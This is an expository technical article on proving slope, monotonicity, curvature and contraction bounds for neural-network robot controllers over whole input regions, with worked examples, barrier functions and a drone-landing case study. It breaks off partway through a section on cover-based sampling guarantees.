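# Certifying derivative and shape bounds of learned robot controllers over whole input regions

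## Checking at points and guaranteeing a region

A robot controller is a function that maps the robot's measured state to a command for its motors. Engineers can write this function by hand or have a computer learn it, either from recorded data or by trial and error in a simulator. A learned controller is usually a neural network with thousands of parameters set during training. It can pass every test and still misbehave at a state between those tested. Certification rules this out by proving mathematically that a property holds at every state in some range. Derivative and shape bounds are properties of this kind. They limit how steeply the command may change as the state changes or how sharply it may bend, or they require that it never fall when some measurement rises.

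### A controller written out

The controller sits in a loop. Sensors measure the state $x$ (positions, angles, velocities), the controller computes a command $u$, the motors carry it out, the robot moves, and the sensors measure again. In slightly simplified notation from Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, the loop is

$$u_k = \pi(x_k), \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k),$$

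where $k$ counts time steps, $\pi$ is the controller, $f$ is the dynamics (how the machine responds to a command) and $w_k$ is a random disturbance. Nobody knows $f$ exactly for a real machine, whereas $\pi$ is a program that anyone with the file can inspect. So it is easier to start with proofs about $\pi$ alone, even though the safety of the robot depends on $f$ as well.

Some of these programs are small enough to run on an ordinary flight-control board. Hegre, Rehberg and colleagues (2025), in *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers*, ran one on a 1.2 kg quadcopter. It takes 15 numbers describing the state and returns 4 motor settings. The network has two hidden layers, of 64 and 32 neurons, and 3,236 parameters in total. The board runs it whenever a new angular velocity arrives, 650 times a second, and each pass takes about 93 microseconds. That is about 390,000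 runs in a ten-minute flight, mostly at states that nobody has tested.

Each layer of such a network does the same simple thing. As Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it, layer $i$ turns the previous layer's output $z_{i-1}$ into

$$z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i).$$

The matrix $W_i$ and the vector $b_i$ hold the learned parameters. The activation function $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, and without it the network would be a single linear map. Hegre and colleagues use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$. Another common choice is tanh, which is smooth and S-shaped. The quadrotor controller in *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) uses tanh and has 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 neurons.

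A network with two hidden neurons fits on one line:

$$v(d) = \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(d - 1.5).$$

Let $d$ be the distance in metres from a robot arm to the nearest person, and let the arm's speed in metres per second be $v = \max(0, d - 0.5) - \max(0, d - 1.5)$. Below 0.5 m both terms are zero and the arm stands still. From 0.5 to 1.5 m only the first term grows, so the speed rises with slope 1. Beyond 1.5 m the second term cancels further growth and the speed stays at 1 m/s. Factories use ramps of this shape. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, describe two production cells where the speed is zero inside a protective field, full outside a warning field, and linear in between. More elaborate laws were possible, but safety assessors can understand a linear ramp.

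With several inputs and outputs, the slope becomes a table of slopes, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial u_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which command $i$ changes with measurement $j$. The quadcopter's Jacobian has 4 × 15 = 60 entries. For a network with two hidden layers and no activation on its output, the chain rule gives

$$J(x) = W_3\, D_2(x)\, W_2\, D_1(x)\, W_1,$$

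where the diagonal matrices $D_1$ and $D_2$ hold the slopes of the activation functions at the current state. The weights are constants, so all the variation comes from the diagonal matrices. Their entries are 0 or 1 for ReLU and lie between 0 and 1 for tanh. In the two-neuron network the formula shrinks to "slope of the first ReLU minus slope of the second", which at $d = 1$ m is 1 − 0 = 1. At the kinks, 0.5 and 1.5 m, a ReLU network has no derivative, and a slope bound there has to cover the slopes on both sides. A tanh network has derivatives of every order, so one can also ask about its curvature.

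The last thing to specify is the input region, the set of states over which the property should hold. It is usually a box, with one interval for each input. The speed controller's region could be the interval from 0 to 2 m, and the quadcopter's would be a box in 15 dimensions.

### Twenty-one passed checks

Write $P(x)$ for "the property holds at $x$". A test at $N$ points establishes

$$P(x_1),\ P(x_2),\ \dots,\ P(x_N).$$

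A region guarantee is a proof of

$$P(x) \ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the region } X.$$

The test checks a finite list of states, but the guarantee covers infinitely many, so checking states one by one cannot establish it. A finer grid is of limited help because the number of points grows so quickly. Ten values for each of the quadcopter's 15 inputs make $10^{15}$ combinations. Its flight controller would take about 3,000 years to evaluate them all, and there would still be gaps between them.

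How much can hide in a gap? Take a robot that slows near a person, with speed $v(d)$ for distances from 0 to 2 m, and the requirement

$$0 \le v'(d) \le 1.5 \quad \text{for every } d \text{ from 0 to 2 m}.$$

The lower bound means that the robot never speeds up because the person has come closer. The upper bound limits how hard it has to brake. Ignoring the robot's own motion, if the person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the speed command drops at $1.6\,v'(d)$, which is at most 2.4 m/s². This is just under the braking deceleration of 2.5 m/s² that *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) uses for an industrial arm, with the same walking speed of 1.6 m/s.

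For a hand-written rule, such a requirement is a calculus exercise. Industry has a rule for this situation, speed and separation monitoring, and according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) the 2025 revision of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 moved its distance formulas into a binding annex. Parma and colleagues give the classical speed limit as

$$v_{\max}(d) = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 - 2a_s(C - d)} - a_s T_r - v_h,$$

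with walking speed $v_h$ = 1.6 m/s, deceleration $a_s$ = 2.5 m/s², reaction time $T_r$ = 0.15 s and minimum distance $C$ = 0.25 m. The arm may start to move at 0.49 m. The slope of the formula is $a_s$ divided by the square root, so it falls steadily from 1.27 at 0.49 m to 0.74 at 2 m. Both bounds hold at every distance in that range, and nobody had to test a single point.

Now suppose that learning has produced this instead:

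$$v(d) = 0.5d + 0.02\,(1 - \cos 20\pi d).$$

A tester who cannot see the formula measures value and slope every 10 cm, at 21 points. At each of them the cosine equals 1, so the value is exactly $0.5d$. The slope is $0.5 + 0.4\pi \sin 20\pi d$, and at each of the points the sine is zero, so the slope is exactly 0.5. Every check passes, with room to spare. Here is what happens between two neighbouring test points:

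| Distance $d$ (m) | Speed $v$ (m/s) | Slope $v'$ | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 0.0500 | 0.50 | yes |
| 0.125 | 0.0825 | 1.76 | no |
| 0.150 | 0.1150 | 0.50 | no |
| 0.175 | 0.1075 | −0.76 | no |
| 0.200 | 0.1000 | 0.50 | yes |

The slope ranges from about −0.76 to 1.76, violating both bounds in each of the 20 gaps. For example, the robot moves faster when the person is 15 cm away than when they are 20 cm away. Halving the spacing to 5 cm would not help the slope check detect the violations, because the slope is also 0.5 at the new points, although checking the speeds there would reveal the ripple.

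The example is contrived. The bounds fail on about 58% of the interval, so a tester who picked points at random would almost certainly have noticed. The example also shows little about safety in the ordinary sense. Even the plain line $0.5d$ lets the robot move at 0.1 m/s with a person 20 cm away, a distance at which it must be stationary according to the figures of Parma and colleagues.

But the trick behind it is general. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Anwer, Chenaud and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of it for networks that learn to solve differential equations. For any finite set of sample points and any other point $x_0$ inside the region, there is a smooth bump function $\varphi$ that equals 1 at $x_0$, while its value and every derivative that the test uses are zero at all the samples. Adding $\beta\varphi$ to the original function changes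 no test result, but it shifts the output at $x_0$ by $\beta$, however large $\beta$ is. The bump can be arbitrarily narrow, so random points offer no certainty either. The paper notes, however, that a given network may be unable to represent the function with the bump added. The argument therefore rules out guarantees based on the samples alone, but not guarantees that also use information about the network.

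Legged robots provide a less contrived example. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a simple walking controller for a four-legged robot and ran four standard push tests in simulation. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. They then trained a second network to select pushes within the same force limits, and it made the robot fall every time. A much stronger controller, used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, lost its balance on a real robot on flat ground when a learned attacker introduced misleading steering commands and orientation errors of up to 3°. The robot stayed up when the errors were limited to 2°.

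These experiments tested for falls after a sequence of disturbances, so they can't be used to estimate how often a slope bound fails between test points. They do show that a controller can complete a thousand trials without falling and still fall when an attacker searches for disturbances that topple it. After further training against the attacks, the controller withstood new attackers even at 5°, but there may still be failures that those attackers didn't find.

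### Proved, refuted, unknown

A verifier is a program that takes a controller, an input region and a property, and tries to determine whether the controller satisfies the property over the whole region. It returns one of three verdicts.

- **Proved.** The property holds at every point of the region.
- **Refuted.** The verifier has found a counterexample, a point in the region where the property fails. For the rippled speed curve, $d$ = 0.175 m will do, and anyone can confirm it with a pocket calculator.
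- **Unknown.** The verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample, perhaps because it ran out of time or because its method is too coarse.

The two-neuron ramp shows how "unknown" can come about for a property that is true. Its slope is never negative. Suppose a verifier uses only the fact that each ReLU has a slope between 0 and 1 somewhere on the interval from 0 to 2 m. The network's slope is the first of these minus the second, so the verifier can conclude only that it lies between −1 and 1. That range includes negative numbers, so there is no proof, and since the property is true there is no counterexample to find. What got lost is a connection between the neurons: the second is never active without the first. (Treating the distances below and above 1.5 m separately would recover it.)

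A verifier is *sound* if it never certifies a false property. It is *complete* if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier can have either property without the other. A program that always answers "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that checks 21 points and prints "proved" when they all pass always gives an answer, but it is unsound, as the rippled curve shows. The methods that Liu and colleagues survey are all sound, but some give up completeness to run faster. That is the right choice for a safety claim, because a false "proved" may lead to an injury, whereas an "unknown" causes delay. Definitions vary a little. For example, *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) treats a false counterexample as a failure of soundness, whereas Liu and colleagues treat it as a failure of completeness.

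A verifier's algorithm can be sound on paper, but verifiers are software and have bugs. The best evidence comes from the field's annual competition, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026). A correct proof or a valid counterexample earned 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost 150. In the regular track, the winner, α,β-CROWN, delivered 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organisers listed as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one; NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94; and Agate, an early prototype by a single developer, had 955.

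A clean record in that list is limited evidence that a verifier is sound, because the organisers generally do not know the true answer to a problem, and a false proof comes to light only if another tool produces a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (2024) therefore offers test problems for exposing unsound verifiers. A version in the 2026 competition contained planted counterexamples that standard search methods struggle to find.

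Most of the competition's problems also cover only a small neighbourhood of a data point, such as one image with slight changes to its pixels. One set, cersyve, is closer to what a robot needs. It has nine control tasks with two to six state variables, and the property must hold over the entire bounded state space.

### Three ways to close the gap

A finite set of checks can be sufficient if more is known about the function. A bound on curvature would have excluded the ripple, and *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) adds a margin to each check to cover how much the function can vary before the next point. Constraints during learning can instead restrict the search to functions that have the property everywhere. *Handling Hard Affine SDP Shape Constraints in RKHSs* (Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó, 2022) does this by replacing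 infinitely many derivative constraints with a finite, stricter set that implies them all. The property can also be proved after learning. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) and *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks* (2026) compute an interval, valid across a whole box, for every entry of the trained network's Jacobian.

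## Derivative and shape bounds, and when they make a robot safe

Intervals for the entries of a Jacobian are useful only once an engineer has decided which requirements those entries should satisfy. Six are common and easy to confuse, but a controller can meet one while badly failing another. As before, $\pi$ is the controller, $J(x)$ its Jacobian and $X$ the input region, here a box.

### Six properties

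A *Lipschitz bound* limits how far the command can move when the state moves:

$$\|\pi(x)-\pi(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } x, y \in X.$$

On a box, this is the same as $\|J(x)\| \le L$ at every point, where $\|J\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Davydov and Bullo (2024) note in *Perspectives on Contractivity in Control, Optimization, and Learning* that with one input and one output, the smallest valid $L$ is the largest value of $|\pi'(x)|$. Such a bound can limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. If the command is an acceleration and the motors follow it exactly, the jerk is $J(x)\dot x$ by the chain rule, so its magnitude cannot exceed $L\|\dot x\|$.

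A *two-sided slope bound* gives every entry of the Jacobian its own interval, $a_{ij} \le \partial\pi_i/\partial x_j \le b_{ij}$. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-certified reinforcement learning*, describe the controllers they certify this way. The speed controller's requirement $0 \le v'(d) \le 1.5$ is a two-sided bound. A Lipschitz bound of 1.5 would be weaker because it also allows a slope of −1.5, which would make the robot speed up as a person approaches. A *one-sided* bound keeps only the upper limit, $\pi' \le b$. For example, the line $-100x$ has a Lipschitz constant of 100 but a one-sided bound of −100.

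*Monotonicity in chosen inputs* fixes the sign of some slopes and leaves the others free. Let $\beta(d, s)$ be a braking command that depends on the distance $d$ to a person and the closing speed $s$. Braking that rises with danger means $\partial\beta/\partial d \le 0$ and $\partial\beta/\partial s \ge 0$. Monotonicity does not limit steepness, so a brake that goes from nothing to full force at exactly 1 m is still monotone.

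A function is *convex* if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. For a smooth function with one output, this holds when the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has no negative eigenvalue anywhere in the region. For a *concave* function, the line never runs above the graph. A concave speed command makes the robot brake harder as a person approaches at a steady pace. The deceleration is then proportional to $v'(d)$, so it grows as the gap closes if $v'$ is larger at shorter distances, as it is for the industrial speed limit in the previous section. With several inputs, checking convexity along each axis is not enough. The function $x_1x_2$ is linear along each axis, but along the diagonal $x_2=-x_1$ it equals $-x_1^2$, which is concave.

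A *curvature bound* limits how sharply a function bends, whereas convexity fixes only the direction in which it bends. For one input, the bound is $|\pi''(x)| \le M$; for several, every eigenvalue of the Hessian must lie between $-M$ and $M$. When the command is a speed, a curvature bound limits jerk. With the person walking steadily at 1.6 m/s, the jerk is $1.6^2\,v''(d) = 2.56\,v''(d)$. The rippled curve that passed 21 checks has second derivatives of up to 79, so its jerk reaches about 200 m/s³. The two-neuron ramp has no finite curvature bound because its slope jumps at 1.5 m, where the commanded deceleration goes instantly from zero to 1.6 m/s².

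A *definite symmetric part* makes sense when there are as many commands as measurements. Suppose someone pushes a robot's hand to position $x$ and the controller answers with a force $F(x)$. Positive stiffness means that moving the hand always changes the force in a way that opposes the movement:

$$(F(x)-F(y))\cdot(x-y) \le -k\,\|x-y\|^2 .$$

Bullo, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2021), in *From Contraction Theory to Fixed Point Algorithms on Riemannian and Non-Euclidean Spaces*, show that such a condition is equivalent to one on derivatives. In this case, no eigenvalue of the symmetric part $\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$ may exceed $-k$. The signs of individual slopes do not settle the matter. Take

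$$F(x) = -Kx, \qquad K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The hand resists a push along either axis with stiffness 1. But if someone pushes it diagonally, by $(1,-1)$, the hand's force is $(3,1)$, which has a component in the direction of the push and so helps the person move the hand.

First-order properties of a ReLU network can be checked from its derivative despite the kinks. *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights* (2023) cites a theorem that a one-sided bound holds between all pairs of points exactly when the derivative condition holds almost everywhere, that is, outside a set of zero volume. Second-order properties cannot be checked this way. The ramp's second derivative is zero except at two points, where it does not exist, so the ramp would pass a convexity test that ignores those points, even though it is not convex.

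### One inequality for most of them

Most of these requirements are instances of a single form, which Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó (2020), in *Hard Shape-Constrained Kernel Machines*, write as

$$0 \le b + Df(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in K .$$

Here $f$ is the function, $K$ is the input region, $b$ is a number and $D$ is a weighted sum of partial derivatives. A two-sided bound requires two such inequalities.

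| Property | In the common form | Robot requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at most 1.5 | $0 \le 1.5 - v'(d)$ | braking within the arm's ability |
| Monotone in closing speed | $0 \le \partial\beta/\partial s$ | harder braking for a faster approach |
| Concave in distance | $0 \le -v''(d)$ | deceleration that grows as the gap closes |
| Curvature at most $M$ | $0 \le M - v''(d)$ and $0 \le M + v''(d)$ | limited jerk |

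The properties that concern whole matrices need the version in the 2022 paper by Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó, in which $Df(x)$ is a symmetric matrix of derivatives and the inequality means that $\mathrm{diag}(b) + Df(x)$ has no negative eigenvalue. Convexity in several inputs is the case where $D$ produces the Hessian. Positive stiffness fits too, because the entries of $-\tfrac12(J+J^\top)$ are weighted sums of slopes. So does a Lipschitz bound, after a standard piece of matrix algebra: $\|J\| \le L$ holds exactly when

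$$\begin{pmatrix} L\,I & J\\ J^\top & L\,I\end{pmatrix}$$

has no negative eigenvalue.

$f$ enters all of these constraints linearly, so if two controllers satisfy one of them, any average of the two does too. This keeps the search for a good controller tractable. Some shape constraints don't have this form. Aubin-Frankowski and Szabó give an example from economics that multiplies $f$ by its own derivative. Another is quasi-convexity, where $f$ at a point between two others never exceeds the larger of its values at those two points.

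Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that always hold, constraints that hold with a stated probability, and constraints that a penalty only encourages. The inequality above is of the first kind because it must hold for all $x$, but learning methods often use only a penalty.

### A gentle controller that always fails

It is tempting to treat a small slope as a safety property in itself. A controller with a small Lipschitz constant never reacts violently, so it looks like the cautious choice. A balancing robot shows what is wrong with this. Reduce it to a single number $x$, its lean away from upright, with the dynamics

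$$\dot x = x + u .$$

The further the robot leans, the faster it falls, and the command $u$ has to push it back.

Suppose that $u(0)=0$ and that the slope of $u$ is never steeper than 0.5 in either direction. For a lean $x>0$, the command can then be no lower than $-0.5x$. Hence

$$\dot x = x + u(x) \ \ge\ x - 0.5x = 0.5x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x(t) \ge x(0)\,e^{0.5t}.$$

The same holds for $x<0$ with the signs reversed. Under any controller that respects the bound, a lean of 1 cm grows to 1 m within 9.2 seconds (in these units). The controller $u=0$ has the smallest possible Lipschitz constant, zero, and still lets the robot fall at the rate $e^{t}$.

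Now suppose instead that $u'(x) \le -1.5$ everywhere. Take two trajectories $x(t)$ and $y(t)$ and let $e = x-y$ be the gap between them. By the mean value theorem, $u(x)-u(y) = u'(\xi)\,e$ for some $\xi$ between $x$ and $y$, so

$$\dot e = e + u(x) - u(y) = (1+u'(\xi))\,e .$$

The bracket is at most −0.5. Multiplying both sides by $2e$ gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}e^2 = 2(1+u'(\xi))\,e^2 \le -e^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad |e(t)| \le e^{-0.5t}\,|e(0)|$$

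The $e$ with an exponent on the right is Euler's number. Any two trajectories approach each other at least this fast. Control theorists call such a system *contracting*. If $u(0)=0$, standing upright is a trajectory, so all the others converge to it. The 1 cm lean shrinks to at most 0.1 mm in the same 9.2 seconds.

Bullo and colleagues give the general rule behind both halves. If $\dot x = F(x)$ and $F' \le b$ everywhere, gaps between trajectories grow no faster than $e^{bt}$. *Non-Euclidean Contraction Theory for Robust Nonlinear Stability* (2021) shows that adding $c\,x$ to a function raises its best one-sided bound by exactly $c$. The robot's own dynamics add 1 to the slope, which turns −1.5 into −0.5 and the gentle controller's lowest slope, −0.5, into +0.5.

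The verdict also depends on the robot. A robot with the dynamics $\dot x = -x + u$ returns to rest by itself. With the gentle controller, its closed-loop slopes lie between −1.5 and −0.5, so it contracts at the rate that the unstable robot reached only with the steep controller.

A controller can also be too steep. Suppose a computer updates the command for the unstable robot only ten times a second and holds it constant in between. From one update to the next, the state becomes $1.105\,x + 0.105\,u(x)$. With $u=-100x$, each update multiplies the lean by about −9.4, so the robot swings from side to side by growing amounts. For a system in discrete steps, Davydov and Bullo require the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the update to be below 1, which in this example means the slope of $u$ must be between about −20 and −1. The slope therefore needs both a lower and an upper bound, which depend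 on the dynamics and the update rate.

No derivative bound can determine where the robot settles, because adding a constant to a command changes none of its derivatives. The controller $u = -1.5x + 0.5$ has a slope of −1.5 everywhere, but it steers every trajectory to $x=1$, where the robot may well be on the floor. The example therefore also needed $u(0)=0$.

So a bound on the controller implies something about safety only when it is combined with facts about the dynamics and at least one fact about the command's actual values. Brunke and colleagues make the same point about the whole field, that a guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem formulation.

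Jin and Lavaei turned this combination into a method. They consider a robot or other plant of the form $\dot x = Ax + Bu + g_t(x)$, where the linear part $A$ must be stable on its own and $g_t$ may be nonlinear and uncertain. For given limits on the controller's partial derivatives, they set up a convex feasibility problem. If it has a solution, every controller within the limits keeps the ratio of output energy to input energy finite, even while learning is still changing the controller. They tried the method on flight formations and on frequency control in power grids. It does not apply to the balancing robot above, because that robot's linear part is unstable.

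### Contraction with several states

With more than one state variable, the closed-loop Jacobian is $A(x) + B(x)J(x)$, where $A$ and $B$ hold the derivatives of the dynamics with respect to the state and the command. The theorem of Bullo and colleagues says that gaps shrink at rate $c$ exactly when

$$P(A+BJ) + (A+BJ)^\top P \preceq -2c\,P \quad \text{at every } x$$

for a positive definite matrix $P$, which sets how distance is measured. (The sign $\preceq$ means that the right side minus the left has no negative eigenvalue.) With $P=I$ this is the definite symmetric part again, now for the whole loop.

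The choice of $P$ can change whether a robot passes the test. Suppose the robot hand from earlier drifts in proportion to the force on it, so that $\dot x = -Kx$. Measured in ordinary distance, some trajectories move apart at first because the stiffness is not positive in every direction. If the second coordinate counts four times as much, which corresponds to $P = \mathrm{diag}(1,16)$, the distance between any two trajectories shrinks at a rate of 0.5. A robot that fails the test in ordinary distance may therefore still be stable. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) also lets the measure of distance vary with the state and with time.

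Contraction also limits the damage from disturbances. If a gust adds a term of size at most 0.1 to the balancing robot's equation, a bound stated by Davydov and Bullo implies that the steep controller keeps the effect on $x$ below 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. All of this requires the slope bound to hold wherever the trajectories go. If it holds only on a region, the safety proof must also show that the state stays inside that region, which is covered in "Certifying the controller together with the robot's dynamics".

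### A second function carries the proof

No real motor can deliver a slope of −1.5 everywhere, because the command would have to grow without limit. If $u$ must stay between −1 and 1, the controller $-1.5x$ reaches its limit at $x=2/3$ and is flat from there on, so the contraction argument no longer holds. An older approach from control theory needs no slope bound on the controller, because it puts the derivative condition on a separate function that measures how well the robot is doing.

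For stability this is a *Lyapunov function* $V$, an energy-like quantity. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, list the conditions. $V$ is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and along the closed-loop motion $\dot x = f_c(x)$ it never rises:

$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V(x)\cdot f_c(x) \le 0 .$$

If the inequality is strict away from the goal, the robot converges to it. For the balancing robot with the steep controller, $V=x^2$ works, because $\dot V = 2x(x+u) \le -x^2$.

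For safety it is a *barrier function* $h$, which is non-negative on a safe set $C$ and negative outside. Write the dynamics as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, with $f$ the motion without any command and $g$ the effect of the command, and let $U$ be the set of commands that the motors can deliver. The rate of change of $h$ then splits into two parts, which are called Lie derivatives:

$$\dot h = \underbrace{\nabla h(x)\cdot f(x)}_{L_f h(x)} + \underbrace{\nabla h(x)\,g(x)}_{L_g h(x)}\,u .$$

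According to Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, $h$ is a control barrier function if

$$\sup_{u\in U}\big[L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u\big] \ \ge\ -\alpha(h(x))$$

at every state in a domain that contains $C$. The function $\alpha$ must be strictly increasing with $\alpha(0)=0$; the literature calls this an extended class-K function. On the boundary $h=0$, so the right side is zero and some available command must stop $h$ from falling. Nagumo found this boundary condition in the 1940s. Further inside, the condition is looser. With $\alpha(h)=2h$, for instance, $h$ may fall, but no faster than $e^{-2t}$, so it never reaches zero.

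The supremum means that *some* command in $U$ has to work. A finished controller issues one particular command at each state, and for it the condition becomes

$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,\pi(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

If $\pi$ is Lipschitz and the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, the robot never leaves $C$. *ReLU Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Systems with Constrained Control* (2026) replaces the supremum with an infimum. This condition is much stricter because it requires even the worst available command to be safe.

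A safety proof can fail if it ignores the motors' limits. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) illustrates this with the same system, $\dot x = x+u$ with $u$ between −1 and 1, and the requirement $x \le 2$. The obvious barrier function is $h = 2-x$, but at $x=2$, $\dot h = -2-u$, which is at most −1 for every available command. Even from $x=1.5$, the strongest push back, $u=-1$, lets the robot pass 2 after about 0.7 seconds.

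The condition can be met on a smaller set, such as the interval $C$ from −0.9 to 0.9, given by $h = 0.81 - x^2$. The best command gives $\dot h = 2|x|(1-|x|)$, which is never negative on $C$. The clipped controller, which commands $-1.5x$ up to the limits of ±1, also satisfies the condition on all of $C$, including the flat parts beyond $|x| = 2/3$ where the slope bound fails. A barrier function can therefore certify a controller even when its slope is not enough to prove it safe.

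The same problem arises in another example from Agrawal and Panagou, in which a car must keep a distance of at least 1.8 seconds times its speed from the car in front and can brake at no more than a quarter of $g$. Ignoring air and rolling resistance, a car exactly at the minimum distance will violate the rule even at full braking if it is closing at more than about 4.4 m/s. Their method removes such states step by step from the set of states that satisfy the rule, until the controller can keep the car inside the remaining set.

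Finding a suitable $h$ is hard in general. *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) says that even verifying a given candidate is notoriously challenging, especially with tight limits on the command. Researchers therefore often train a neural network to serve as $h$. Because the barrier condition contains $\nabla h$, proving it over a region requires bounds on the network's derivatives (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, 2025). "Splitting the region until the verifier reaches an answer" describes how verifiers do this.

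If the controller is fixed and $\alpha$ is linear, the barrier condition is linear in $h$ and its derivatives. This is nearly the common form above, except that the weights vary with the state because they contain the dynamics. If $h$ is fixed instead, the condition is linear in the controller's values. When a program learns both at once, the term $L_g h(x)\,\pi(x)$ multiplies one unknown by the other, so the averaging property no longer holds.

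### Neural Lander

*Neural Lander* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2018) used a slope bound as part of a stability proof for a drone controller. Close to the ground, air from a drone's rotors is blocked and adds lift, which makes precise landings difficult. Shi, Shi and colleagues trained a ReLU network with four hidden layers to predict this extra force, using data from a single flight of about six minutes in which an expert pilot flew a 1.47 kg quadcopter by hand. The rest of the controller was conventional. It computed the force needed to follow the planned path and subtracted the network's prediction.

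The Lipschitz bound applied to the network, not the whole controller. During training, the team used spectral normalisation, rescaling each weight matrix so that the product of the layers' largest stretch factors could not exceed a chosen value. The resulting constant, $L_a$, appears twice in the proof.

Its first use is to resolve a circularity. The controller needs the extra force to compute the motor speeds, but that force depends on the motor speeds. The network therefore takes the previous command as input. A change in that command changes the predicted force by at most $L_a$ times as much, and the new command by at most $\sigma L_a$ times as much, where $\sigma$ is the largest factor by which the conversion from forces to motor commands can stretch a vector. If $\sigma L_a < 1$ and the drone's state stays fixed, the repeated calculation is a contraction and converges to a single command.

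The second use is in the stability proof. Let $s$ combine the errors in velocity and position, let $\lambda$ be the smallest feedback gain and $m$ the mass, and take $V = \tfrac12 m\|s\|^2$ as the Lyapunov function. Suppose that the network's prediction is never wrong by more than $\epsilon$, and that the command changes by at most $\rho\|s\|$ from one step to the next. Then

$$\dot V \le -(\lambda - L_a\rho)\,\|s\|^2 + \epsilon\,\|s\| .$$

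If $\lambda > L_a\rho$, the error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than $\epsilon/(\lambda - L_a\rho)$. The feedback gain has to outweigh the slope of the learned model, much as the balancing robot's controller needed a slope that outweighed the 1 in the dynamics.

The weak point is $\epsilon$, the limit on the prediction error over all relevant states and commands. The team assumed this limit and justified it with the general observation that neural networks do well on data similar to their training data. The slope bound does not provide such a limit without further information about the true force. The limit on how fast the command changes also rests partly on the approximation that the motors and the attitude control react much faster than the position control.

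In flight tests, the drone with the learned model landed with no remaining height error, compared with 13 cm for a conventional controller without the model. When the drone flew an ellipse low over a table and past its edge, the model reduced the height error from 15.3 to 2.7 cm. These comparisons mostly measure the benefit of predicting the force at all. There is less evidence for the slope bound itself. The team reports that without spectral normalisation the controller could produce unexpected outputs and crash the drone, but gives no count of such failures. The normalised network was also smoother at descent speeds between 1 and 2 m/s, which the training flight had not covered.

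Later work also learned the certificates. Soon-Jo Chung, who co-wrote Neural Lander, also co-wrote the 2021 tutorial on contraction theory for learned controllers. The 2022 survey by Dawson and colleagues cites learned certificates for walking robots, for quadcopters in turbulent propeller wash, and for groups of more than 1,000 agents. Neural Lander proves by hand that $V$ decreases, which is possible because its $V$ is a simple formula. If $V$ is instead a trained network, it needs its own region guarantee.

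## What a finite number of samples can establish

The rippled speed curve passed 21 checks but violated both slope bounds in every gap between them. Together with a proven limit on how fast the slope can change, 21 such checks can prove that a curve stays within its slope bounds everywhere. Without that limit, random tests can still support the weaker claim that the bounds probably fail on only a small part of the region.

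### A margin at every centre

Let $g$ be a function that should be non-negative on the whole input region $X$. For the braking limit, $g(d) = 1.5 - v'(d)$. Suppose that $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, and choose points $c_1, \dots, c_N$ such that every point of $X$ lies within a distance $\delta$ of at least one of them. These points are the centres of a *cover* with radius $\delta$. Then

$$g(c_i) \ge L\delta \ \text{ at every centre} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } x \in X .$$

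The proof takes one line. Any $x$ in the region has a centre $c_i$ within $\delta$, so

$$g(x) \ \ge\ g(c_i) - L\,\|x - c_i\| \ \ge\ L\delta - L\delta \ =\ 0 .$$

The margin $L\delta$ is the most that $g$ can lose between a centre and the farthest point that relies on it.

In the speed example, the 21 test distances are 10 cm apart, so they cover the interval from 0 to 2 m with radius 0.05 m. The two functions to check are $v'$ and $1.5 - v'$, and the Lipschitz constant of both is the largest value of $|v''|$. If $|v''|$ is proved never to exceed 10, the margin is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The measured slope is 0.5 at every test point, which is 0.5 above the lower bound and 1.0 below the upper. Both bounds therefore hold at every distance, although the lower one has no slack.

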